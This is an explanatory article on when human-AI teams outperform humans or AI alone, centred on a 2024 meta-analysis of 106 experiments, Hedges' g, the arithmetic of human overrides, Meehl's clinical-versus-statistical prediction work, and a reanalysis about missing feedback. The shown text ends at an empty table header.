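# When Human-AI Teams Outperform Humans or AI Alone: The Experimental and Meta-Analytic Evidence

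## How the performance of a human-AI team is measured

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same task. For example, a radiologist reads an X-ray alongside a program's estimate of what is wrong, a judge deciding on bail looks at a computed risk score, or a writer reworks a chatbot's draft. People set up such teams hoping that each partner will make up for the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the teams did better than people working alone but worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

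The same teams look like a success or a failure depending on the yardstick, so it matters exactly what the researchers compared with what.

### The three arms of an experiment

A full experiment has three conditions, or arms. People do the task unaided in the human-alone arm, the AI system does it by itself in the AI-alone arm, and people do it with the system's output available in the combination arm. Some researchers put different people in the human-alone and combination arms. Others use the same people in both, which removes differences in skill between groups but lets people carry over what they learned from one arm to the other.

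A human-AI team achieves human-AI synergy when it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. It achieves human augmentation when it outperforms the human alone, whether or not it also outperforms the AI. Some researchers call synergy "complementarity", and *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "complementary team performance".

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference between augmentation and synergy with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. The combination beat people alone by 14 percentage points, which is augmentation, but did 4 points worse than the AI alone. The same experimenters gave people from the same pool a bird-identification task, with the same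 interface and an AI that was again 73% accurate. People alone scored 81% and the combination 90%, which is synergy because it beat both people and the AI alone.

A study that doesn't test the AI alone can show augmentation but not synergy. Without that test, the hotel-review experiment would have shown only that accuracy rose from 55% for people alone to 69% for people with the AI. If the AI scored 60% alone, that result would be synergy, but if it scored 73%, the people made the AI's results worse. Hemmer and colleagues remark that much of the work showing that teams outperform individual people did not check whether the teams also outperform the AI.

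Augmentation is still the right measure in some settings. If law, ethics or safety rules out letting the AI act alone, the useful comparison is between 55% for the human alone and 69% for the team, not with the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues agree, but argue that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems mean synergy, since otherwise one would just use the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

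A team can beat both of its members only if they fail on different cases and someone knows which of them to believe. Averaging their scores cannot produce this gain, because the average of 81 and 73 lies between the two. If the people and the AI in the hotel-review task made their errors independently, both would be wrong on 0.45 × 0.27, or about 12%, of the reviews. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either gave it would then score 88%, though this maximum would be lower if both tended to misjudge the same reviews. The actual participants, who had to decide for themselves which answer to trust, scored 69%.

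Hemmer and colleagues trace such differences in error to differences in information and in capability. In their experiment on house prices, the AI worked from a table of facts about each property, while the participants also saw a photograph. To study differences in capability, where partners process the same material differently, they used image classification and two AI models whose abilities differed from people's in different ways. Both kinds of difference gave the teams more potential to outperform their members, and the teams realized enough of it to reach synergy.

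### Effect sizes and pooled results

Percentages are fine for comparing two arms of one experiment. They are no help in comparing an experiment that counts correct diagnoses with one that scores summaries out of seven or times how long a task takes. Meta-analysts, who combine the results of many studies statistically, therefore convert each result to a common scale. The one that Vaccaro and colleagues use is Hedges' g: the difference between two average scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation and corrected for small samples. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores scatter around their average. In symbols,

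$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2-2)-1}\right)\times\frac{M_{\text{team}} - M_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where M stands for an average score, s for the pooled standard deviation, and the two n's for the sizes of the groups.

If the hotel-review averages came from 50 scores in each group, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team's difference from the AI, 69 − 73 = −4 points, would be −0.4 standard deviations. Multiplying by 0.992, the correction for groups of this size, gives a g of about −0.40. The assumption is a little artificial for the AI, since a fixed program run on the same cases gets the same score every time. The team's difference from people alone is 14 points, which gives a g of about 1.39. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so the same results show a very large augmentation effect and a small-to-medium loss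 on synergy.

The value of g depends on the standard deviation as much as on the difference in scores. If the standard deviation had been 5, the same 4-point shortfall would have given a g of about −0.79. Readers therefore cannot convert g back into percentage points without knowing the standard deviation, and two experiments with the same g may differ a good deal in how many more cases people got right.

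Each g also has a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the interval for the comparison with the AI runs from about −0.79 to almost zero. A single experiment of this size is barely large enough to distinguish a 4-point loss from no loss, which is the main reason researchers pool results from many experiments.

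Vaccaro and colleagues pool the experiments with a random-effects model, which treats each experiment as having its own true effect and estimates both the average of those effects and how widely they vary. A simpler method would assume that every experiment estimates the same true effect and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. That assumption is unrealistic here because the tasks differ so much; in one experiment doctors look at skin lesions, and in another crowdworkers read reviews. The model also accounts for the dependence between effect sizes from the same experiment, since one experiment often yields several.

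I² measures heterogeneity as the share of the variation among results that is not due to sampling error. At an I² of 0%, chance alone could account for the differences between experiments. At 90%, nearly all of the variation reflects real differences in tasks, people, systems or methods, so the average effect is a poor guide to any one setting. For example, if the average effect were −0.2 and the true effects followed a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average team would perform worse than its better member, but about a third of the settings would show synergy.

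Researchers try to explain that scatter with moderators, which are features of the studies associated with larger or smaller effects. One moderator is task type. In a decision task, such as judging whether a review is fake, a person chooses among a fixed set of options (Vaccaro and colleagues also count numerical estimates as decision tasks). A creation task has an open-ended product, such as a text, an image or a plan. A moderator analysis compares the average effects in the two groups of studies. Because task types aren't randomly assigned to studies, a difference between the groups may have another cause, such as a difference in the kind of AI or participant.

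Synergy requires a team to outscore whichever partner, human or AI, did better on average alone. When the two are nearly level, luck helps decide which one scores higher. The higher score is then likely to be a slight overestimate, so the test is a little harder for teams to pass than the definition suggests.

### When a person has the last word

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the AI supplied some input and a person then made the final decision. Organisations use the same arrangement as a safeguard, sometimes because the law requires it. At such a human checkpoint, a person must approve, or may override, an automated decision before it takes effect. This lets the person stop the AI's mistakes, but it also lets them overrule its correct answers.

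Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *c* be the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team ends up right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the person left its answer alone, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *w*), or the AI was wrong and the person fixed it, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*c*. So

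$$\text{team accuracy} = a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

Subtract *a*, the accuracy of the AI alone, and what remains is (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*. The team beats the AI only if

$$(1-a)c > aw$$

or in words, only if the person corrects more cases than he or she spoils. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sets out the same bookkeeping for a purely automatic case, in which a method overrides a vote among AI answers. There the change in accuracy equals rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. Overrides that replace one wrong answer with another cancel out of the sum, though they still take up somebody's time when the one overriding is a person.

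A reviewer might correct 30% of the AI's errors and change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones (*c* = 0.30, *w* = 0.05). The table shows the results for this reviewer with AI systems of different accuracy.

| AI alone | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled per 100 cases | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.0 | 3.5 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 | 88.5% |
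| 99% | 0.3 | 4.95 | 94.35% |

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of an AI's wrong answers (*c*) and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones (*w*). This reviewer raises the accuracy of a 70% AI to 75.5% but lowers that of a 90% AI to 88.5%. The reviewer is equally careful in both cases, but the better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 86% for this reviewer. To improve on a 90% AI, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a given wrong answer as a given right one, and to improve on a 99% AI, more than 99 times as likely.

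The person's own accuracy does not appear in the formula, so someone who would do badly alone can still improve on a strong AI's results by overriding it rarely and at the right moments. But Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it, and Cabrera, Perer and Hong's results are consistent with this. On the bird images, the team was 17 percentage points more accurate than an AI that was wrong 27% of the time, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. On the hotel reviews, people working with an equally accurate AI changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

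Researchers call accepting wrong AI output overreliance, which keeps *c* low, and rejecting correct AI output underreliance, which raises *w*. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will probably make them overrule more wrong answers and more right ones. If the AI is 90% accurate, a 10-point rise in *c* improves the team's accuracy only if *w* rises by less than about 1.1 points. Total overreliance wastes the reviewer's salary but does not reduce accuracy, because a reviewer who approves everything has *c* = *w* = 0 and the team scores exactly what the AI scores.

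If anything, the table overstates how much the reviewer helps, because it holds *c* fixed while the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, draws on the finding that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of targets when targets are rare. It also cites Bastani and Cachon's calculation that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. If the reviewer above caught only 15% of the 90%-accurate AI's errors, the team's accuracy would fall to 87%.

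*c* and *w* are hard to measure because someone has to know which of the AI's answers were wrong, and one way to know is to plant errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of a language-model system that rates teaching videos, experts checked a mixture of correct AI outputs and planted errors. They flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Flagging an error doesn't guarantee correcting it, but if the experts had corrected every error they flagged and replaced every correct output they flagged with a wrong answer, they would have improved the results only of an AI that was less than about 81% accurate.

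This analysis treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often false. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including, even beside a more accurate AI, if they prevent rare but very serious errors. If the errors the person catches are, on average, *K* times as bad as the ones they introduce, the checkpoint is worthwhile when (1 − *a*)*cK* exceeds *aw*. For the reviewer and the 90% AI, *K* has to be above 1.5. That threshold is low for medicine, where missing a cancer may be far worse than ordering a needless scan, but researchers would still need to show that the errors people catch are the more serious ones.

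### Clinical against statistical prediction

Psychologists and sociologists compared human judgment with formulas long before they could test AI. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, date the earliest comparison they know of to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable. Prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than this tally and failure much worse, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

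In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction in the book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts mentally. In statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines them. Meehl found 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strict one was, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better, according to the passages that Pollock transcribes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl was cautious about this result. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and Meehl wrote that little was known about how skilled the clinicians were.

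One of the studies Meehl reviewed included a condition similar to a human-AI team. Melton asked fourteen counselors to forecast the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen, and a regression equation made the same forecasts from a test score and high school rank. The counselors had both of these, more test results and an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven of them were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. When counselors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the equation, though the difference was of borderline significance. The predictions did help weak forecasters do as well as good ones, so in present-day terms Melton found augmentation without synergy.

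Nearly half a century after Meehl's book, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) strengthened the evidence with a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behavior that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl, who described the same work before its full publication, reported that 64 studies favored the formula, 8 favored the clinician and 64 found the two roughly equal. A study counted as favoring one method only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

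In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more, and the formula never had information that the clinicians lacked. Experience and years of training made little difference. Grove and Meehl looked for an area in which clinicians reliably did better but found none, and the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common.

Most of these studies compare the two partners working alone, so they show which is better but not how the two perform together. Practitioners responded to this gap by saying that they use both methods and that the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl rejected this answer as an evasion, arguing that someone with a file of facts about one patient or prisoner must still combine them into one prediction, either by judgment or by rule. Their argument is strong against a clinician who glances at the formula and then relies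 on intuition, as Melton's counselors apparently did, but weaker against someone who overrules the formula only after seeing information that it didn't include.

The older result also applies to a limited range of problems. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, offers a modern theoretical justification of Meehl's finding and stresses that Meehl's prediction problems had a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Parole and first-year grades fit that description, as do most decision tasks in current experiments. Writing a story or a business plan does not, because there is no short list of outcomes to choose from.

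## The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Meehl and his successors had few studies of people and formulas working together. By the early 2020s, researchers in several fields were testing how people performed with AI advice, but their results conflicted. Some teams achieved synergy, meaning they outperformed both the human and the AI working alone, while others did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues collected these experiments to find out how often synergy occurs and under what conditions.

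Their first version covered only 25 papers, according to *Peer Review Information*, the file of referee reports and replies published by Nature Human Behaviour. It also proposed a new ratio for scoring teams and included experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early large language model. One referee liked the review but thought the experiments merely added one more result of the kind it had just analyzed. Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the experiments, replaced the ratio with Hedges' g, and roughly tripled the number of papers.

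### How they chose the experiments

The researchers registered their criteria in advance, which limited their freedom to pick studies after seeing the results. A paper had to describe an original experiment and report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the combination, with enough detail to calculate standard deviations. The researchers searched the ACM Digital Library, the Association for Information Systems eLibrary and the Web of Science for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed citations forward and backward from the papers that qualified. The initial search produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. These described 106 experiments with separate groups of participants.

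The meta-analysis included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. This requirement excluded much of the early work on generative AI, which usually compared people with and without the tool but didn't score the tool's output on its own. It also excluded tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where working together might matter most.

The 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experimenters tried several kinds of AI advice or measured several outcomes. Effect sizes from the same experiment can share errors. If an experimenter compares three kinds of advice with one unaided group, and that group happens to contain weak performers, all three kinds look better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which separates the chance variation that comes from testing a limited number of people, real variation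 among the effect sizes within an experiment, and real variation between experiments.

### Worse than the better partner

On average, the human-AI teams did somewhat worse than the better of the two partners working alone (synergy g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). "Many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better," Malone told MIT Sloan. The teams did substantially better than people working without AI (augmentation g = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74).

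The first number compares the teams with whichever was better in each case, the people or the AI, not with the AI alone. A table in the supplement compares the teams with the AI alone in all 370 cases. The teams did slightly better, at 0.30, though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. A team can do better on average than both people and the AI, yet do worse than the better of the two on every task. Suppose that people score 55% on one task and 90% on another, the AI scores 73% and 70%, and the team scores 69% and 86%. The team averages 77.5%, compared with 72.5% for people and 71.5% for the AI, but on each task it scores four points below the better of the two.

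The −0.23 is the team's loss relative to using either the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better on each task. An organization can make that choice if it has measured both, but might reasonably prefer the team if it hasn't.

The effects also varied widely around the average. I² was 97.7% for synergy, and about three quarters of the total variation was between experiments. The estimated variance of the true effects was 1.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% are above zero. Similarly, 140 of the 315 observed effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks (44%) were positive. Someone who knew only that a system combined a person with an AI would have little idea whether the combination gained or lost.

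### Which experiments showed gains

The moderator analyses are attempts to explain this spread. The table gives the pooled synergy effect for the main subgroups. "Shallow" models are simpler machine-learning methods, and "deep" models are many-layered neural networks. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, the researchers make up the AI's answers themselves.

| Subgroup | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
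| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Creation task | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Decision task | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Decision with two options | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Decision among several categories | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.39 |
| Numerical estimate | −0.81 | −1.20 to −0.43 |
| Deep model | −0.02 | −0.27 to 0.24 |
| Shallow model | −0.59 | −0.85 to −0.33 |
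| Wizard of Oz | −0.15 | −0.64 to 0.35 |
| Published 2020 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| Published 2021 | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
| Published 2022 | 0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
| Published 2023 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

Whether people or the AI performed better alone made by far the biggest difference to the teams' results. In the 121 cases where people were better, the teams beat both partners by a medium-sized margin, but in the 249 where the AI was better, they fell short of it by a slightly larger margin. Vaccaro and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, but testing several comparisons is unlikely to explain a gap of a full standard deviation. Augmentation, the team's gain over people working alone, was 0.74 when the AI was stronger and 0.40 when people were.

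Task type mattered too, though the evidence is more limited. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes, about 9%, came from creation tasks. Their average of 0.19 is not significantly different from zero, but it is significantly higher than the −0.27 average for decision tasks. MIT Sloan's account of the study lists content creation among the tasks where teams are most likely to succeed, but these results don't support a claim that strong.

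Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks favor teams because they mix inspiration with routine work. For example, a person decides what an illustration should show and the AI fills in the detail. Another explanation is that the AI systems of the time were poor at creating things. On creation tasks, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52, so people were probably the stronger partner in most of these experiments. The benefit of creation tasks and the benefit of having a stronger human may therefore be the same effect. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator in a separate regression, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

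Results also varied widely among the decision tasks. Choices between two options and numerical estimates produced large losses, while choices among several categories produced a small gain that chance could explain. The last group contains 180 effect sizes, more than half of those for decision tasks, so the claim that teams lose on decisions is wrong for about half the evidence. One possible reason for the difference is that an AI's wrong answer is easier to spot when it is one of ten bird species than when it is a yes or no, but none of these studies tested that.

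The pooled loss comes from the papers of 2020 and 2021. The averages for 2022 and 2023 are close to zero or slightly positive, with wide intervals. After a referee asked about this variation, Vaccaro and colleagues added a short section that describes it as a possible sign of progress, perhaps because researchers had begun designing studies to elicit synergy. The variation may also reflect a changing mix of tasks and models. The improvement did not last. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, obtained −0.35 from a largely separate and newer set of studies using generative AI.

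### Explanations, confidence and divided work

Synergy did not detectably differ when the AI explained its answers or showed how sure it was, though many of the experimenters had hoped these features would help. The synergy effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. It was −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without, and the intervals overlap so much that a modest benefit remains possible. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less effort into these features. However, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations had little chance to help in studies that never told participants the right answers.

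Expertise made no difference either, with experts and non-experts both averaging −0.23. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, did slightly worse than other participants (−0.29 against −0.14), but this difference, too, could be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend instead that researchers study the division of labor, in which the designer assigns separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. They list it among the significant moderators, but it was not significant. Only three experiments divided labor this way, and their four effect sizes average 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

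The three experiments are still worth describing, because they show how different the arrangement can be from a person checking an answer:

- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists give an AI feedback on particular features of a patient's movements, after which the AI made the assessment. This team was right 93% of the time, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- Hemmer and colleagues, in a study of 2023, trained a model to classify images and also to predict how well a person would do on each one. The model kept the images where it expected to do better and passed on the rest. The combined accuracy was 84%, while people alone scored 67% and the AI alone 75%.
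- Lai and colleagues had an AI draft summaries of online posts for people to edit. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

The last of these is a creation task on which people were the stronger partner. It met both favorable conditions in the table, yet the team still did worse than people alone. Starting from a mediocre draft seems to have hurt the quality of the writers' work more than it helped.

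### The hotel reviews and the birds

Vaccaro and colleagues use two tasks to explain why relative performance matters so much. On the fake hotel reviews, the team's accuracy was 69%, below the AI's 73%, while on the bird photographs the team reached 90% and beat both the humans and the AI working alone. They hypothesize that people who were better than the AI at recognizing birds were also better at judging when to trust it, while people who were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews were also worse at judging when to trust it, which lowered the team's accuracy.

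The comparison is less straightforward in the original paper. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave 225 crowdworkers 30 items each from one of three tasks, which involved reviews, birds or satellite images. The AI was simulated and made a fixed pattern of mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one difficult group and one of five from another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%, although the experimenters told participants that it was 90% accurate.

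For each task, one group of participants worked alone and a second saw the AI's predictions. A third saw the predictions and, on difficult items, a note about the AI's performance on that type of item, for example that it is right only 20% of the time. The study was designed to test these notes, which Cabrera and colleagues call behavior descriptions. The difficult reviews were those with fewer than 50 words or more than three exclamation marks. The difficult birds were two similar species of wren and two of woodpecker.

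The team scores of 69% and 90% almost certainly belong to the people who received the notes. Cabrera and colleagues report that this group beat unaided people by 6 to 22 points on the reviews. The midpoint of that interval is 14 points, exactly the difference between the unaided score of 55% and the team score of 69%. On the birds, the interval is 0 to 16 points, and its midpoint of 8 is close to the 9-point difference between the unaided score of 81% and the team score of 90%. People who saw only the AI's predictions did not do significantly better than unaided people on either task.

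In the bird experiment, participants could distinguish the two woodpeckers reasonably well by themselves. When they saw the AI's prediction without a note about its weaknesses, they followed its mistakes and did significantly worse on those birds than people with no AI. They recovered once the experimenters told them that the AI confuses the two species. They had the skill to correct the AI but did not know when to use it until someone told them. This is some evidence against the idea that people who are good at a task can also judge when to trust the AI.

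On the hotel reviews, a novice could have scored well using only the notes and the AI's answers. There are only two possible answers, so if an AI is right on 20% of a certain kind of review, the opposite answer is right on 80%. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on every ordinary review and reversed it on every difficult one would have scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading the reviews. The participants scored 69%. They did no better on the difficult reviews than people without notes, and they improved mostly by following the AI more often on the ordinary ones. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who learned the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it.

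Vaccaro and colleagues leave the satellite images out of their comparison. People alone were right about 90% of the time on these images and led the AI by much more than they did on the birds, yet accuracy did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Participants noticed and corrected the AI's mistakes without any notes, as the hypothesis predicts, but the AI could add very little because they were already so accurate. A human lead therefore helps only up to a point, since the weaker partner must still be right in some cases where the stronger one is wrong. With 25 people per condition, none of these results is precise.

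### When a person should overrule the AI

A simple model shows how much of the pattern needs explaining. Suppose that whenever a person and the AI disagree, the person sticks with their own answer in a fixed share *s* of cases, whoever is right, and otherwise adopts the AI's. If *h* is the person's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's, then

$$\text{team accuracy} = s\,h + (1-s)\,a$$

This follows because the team gets right all the cases that both partners get right, a share *s* of those that only the person gets right, and 1 − *s* of those that only the AI gets right. The team's score always lies between the two partners' scores, so this person can never achieve synergy. The review team's 69% fits the formula with *s* = 0.22, so someone who sided with the AI in 78% of disagreements, without knowing which of them was right, would have done just as well.

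For this indiscriminate person, the condition for a useful override, (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*, reduces to *h* > *a*, so overruling the AI helps only if the person is more accurate than the AI. To improve on a more accurate AI, people must keep their own answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and this difference must be larger the further their accuracy falls below the AI's.

People don't have to be especially bad at judging the AI to produce the loss of 0.54 when the AI is better. They would cause a loss by weighting its advice indiscriminately, or by judging it decently but not well enough to make up for the gap in accuracy. The gain of 0.46 when people are better is stronger evidence for Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis, because indiscriminate weighting would put the team below the human baseline. In those experiments, people must have accepted the AI's advice more often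 when it was right than when it was wrong.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach a related conclusion with a formal model that makes no assumptions about how either partner thinks. They prove that synergy depends on using one partner to identify and correct at least some of the other's errors. In seven sets of clinical data, they also find a pattern they call a dominance trap, in which people working with a much stronger AI stop correcting it. This can explain why a team does no better than the AI alone, but not why it does worse, since a person who never intervenes leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged. Losses as large as those in the meta-analysis come from people who intervene and are wrong.

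Even in experiments that found synergy, the cause may not have been good judgment about the AI. When a referee doubted that teams would often beat the stronger partner, Vaccaro and colleagues first cited a 2021 study by Bansal and others as a counterexample. Its participants received AI recommendations with explanations. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalyzed the study's 65,840 answers. On every item that the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. The gains came almost entirely from people accepting the AI's correct answers, and were 21% to 38% of what perfect choices between the two partners would have achieved.

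Riedl and Weidmann then asked whether the result would carry over to new questions of the same kind. The teams would still be expected to beat both partners on two tasks that involved judging whether a text was positive or negative, but not on logic questions from the American law school admission test. The meta-analysis's results may also fail to carry over to new questions, because it weights results by how much participants vary and doesn't account for how few items some of them saw. Accuracy scores in its sample are based on anywhere from 15 to 500 images.

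A stronger AI doesn't always rule out synergy, however. In other data that Riedl and Weidmann analyzed, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and people with GPT-4o did better than either. Working with the AI also helped people on questions that it could not solve alone. Nearly all the systems in the meta-analysis gave a single recommendation for the person to accept or reject, which leaves less room for a person and an AI to reach an answer that neither had at the start.

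### How robust the averages are

The loss on synergy does not depend on any one study. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out each effect size, experiment and paper in turn, the estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 and remained significant. Removing 11 outliers gave −0.25, and grouping the results by paper instead of by experiment gave −0.22. Excluding the values they had estimated, some by measuring published graphs, gave −0.21.

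Publication bias is a bigger concern for augmentation than for synergy. If researchers tend to leave disappointing small experiments unpublished, the small experiments that are published will show larger effects than the big ones. Using two standard tests, Vaccaro and colleagues found clear evidence of this pattern for augmentation (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001) but not for synergy (p = 0.44 and p = 0.12). They suggest that researchers and journals care mainly about whether AI helps people, so that result determines what gets published. They did not adjust the augmentation estimate of 0.64, because correction methods can overshoot, and it is probably somewhat too high. Any bias in the synergy result would presumably favor teams that did well, so the true average would be lower than −0.23.

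The choice of baseline biases the result in the opposite direction, but only slightly, because the higher of two nearly equal scores tends to be an overestimate. Suppose people and an AI have exactly equal ability, the AI's score is fixed, and the human-alone arm has 25 people. Their average will typically miss its true value by about 0.2 standard deviations. The people become the baseline if their average is above the AI's score, and otherwise the AI does. This makes the baseline too high by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, so a team with the same ability as its members would appear to do worse than the baseline (g = −0.08).

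With 50 people the bias is about −0.06, and if the AI's score is as uncertain as the people's, it is −0.11 with 25 in each arm. The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap between human and AI performance grows. With 25 people and a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, it is smaller than 0.002 in magnitude. It would be larger in small samples of specialists. But even if people and AI had truly been equal in every comparison in the meta-analysis, with groups of 25, the bias would account for less than half of the overall effect of −0.23. It also can't explain the large losses when the AI was stronger, because most of the bias arises when the human-alone group scores high by chance and becomes the baseline. Those cases are counted among the comparisons where people appeared to outperform the AI, so the gain of 0.46 in that group is, if anything, an underestimate.

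A more serious limit is that the researchers mostly studied one arrangement. Most of the tasks were decisions, and in nearly all the systems a person had the final say. The settings were usually artificial, with little at stake for the participants. The averages are good evidence about people who approve or override AI recommendations, but very weak evidence about other ways of sharing work.

The referees also disagreed about what the study should count as success. The first revision used the term "weak synergy" for a team that outperformed only the human or only the AI. A referee objected that by this standard a person using a search engine or a word processor has synergy with it: "Technically this is true of using Google too." Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and renamed the comparison with people alone "human augmentation".

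Another referee made the more basic objection that people stay involved in bail decisions or radiology to prevent rare but terrible mistakes, and average performance cannot show whether they do. Vaccaro and colleagues replied that the referee's remarks about the ratio and the GPT-3 experiments no longer applied because the paper no longer included either, but they added the passage on rare errors, which recommends measures that weigh errors by their severity. Most of the data they pooled lack such measures. Of the 370 effect sizes, 315 are accuracy scores on decision tasks, so a team that introduced errors in three easy cases and caught one disastrous error would count as a loss.

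## The reanalysis that points to missing feedback

In most of the experiments behind the negative average, participants never learned whether their answers were right. Berger and colleagues argue that this lack of feedback explains much of the disappointing result. People who never find out when an AI was wrong can't learn when to trust it, so the experiments mostly showed how people cope with an unfamiliar system rather than what they could do with experience. They posted their reanalysis of the same 74 papers in December 2025, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in October 2026.

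The argument has a precedent in research on how people handle probability. People often decide badly when they read a description of the odds, but come close to what probability theory recommends when they experience the same odds over many trials. Psychologists who used only written descriptions therefore got a gloomier picture of human reasoning than those who let people learn. Berger and colleagues suspect that research on human-AI teams has a similar problem. They also cite Hullman and colleagues, who point out that in some human-AI experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the correct response.

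### What participants had a chance to learn

Two researchers independently coded each of the 74 studies for features that help or hinder learning. Only 10 studies gave any outcome feedback, meaning they told participants the correct answer after each case. Those 10 supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Participants typically came for a single session and had no practice, and the median number of cases they worked through was 30. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online. Feedback was similarly rare in an earlier survey by Lai and colleagues, which found it in only 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decision making.

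Even with feedback, 30 cases would not be many to learn from. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes about three errors in 30 cases, and it is hard to work out from three errors what kind of case the AI gets wrong.

Most of the studies with feedback also reported only average performance over all the trials, which mixes people's first attempts with their later ones. Berger and colleagues found three published datasets with results for each trial. In these, participants sided more with a better-performing AI as the trials went on, provided the experiment gave them informative signals. The researchers conclude that their estimates may understate how much learning helps. That is plausible for augmentation, but people who learn only to follow a stronger AI cannot achieve synergy.

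### Synergy with and without feedback

Since no study had varied feedback experimentally, Berger and colleagues compared studies that gave feedback with studies that didn't. They report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. A value near 1 is uninformative, and researchers usually call a value above 10 strong evidence.

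| Studies | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
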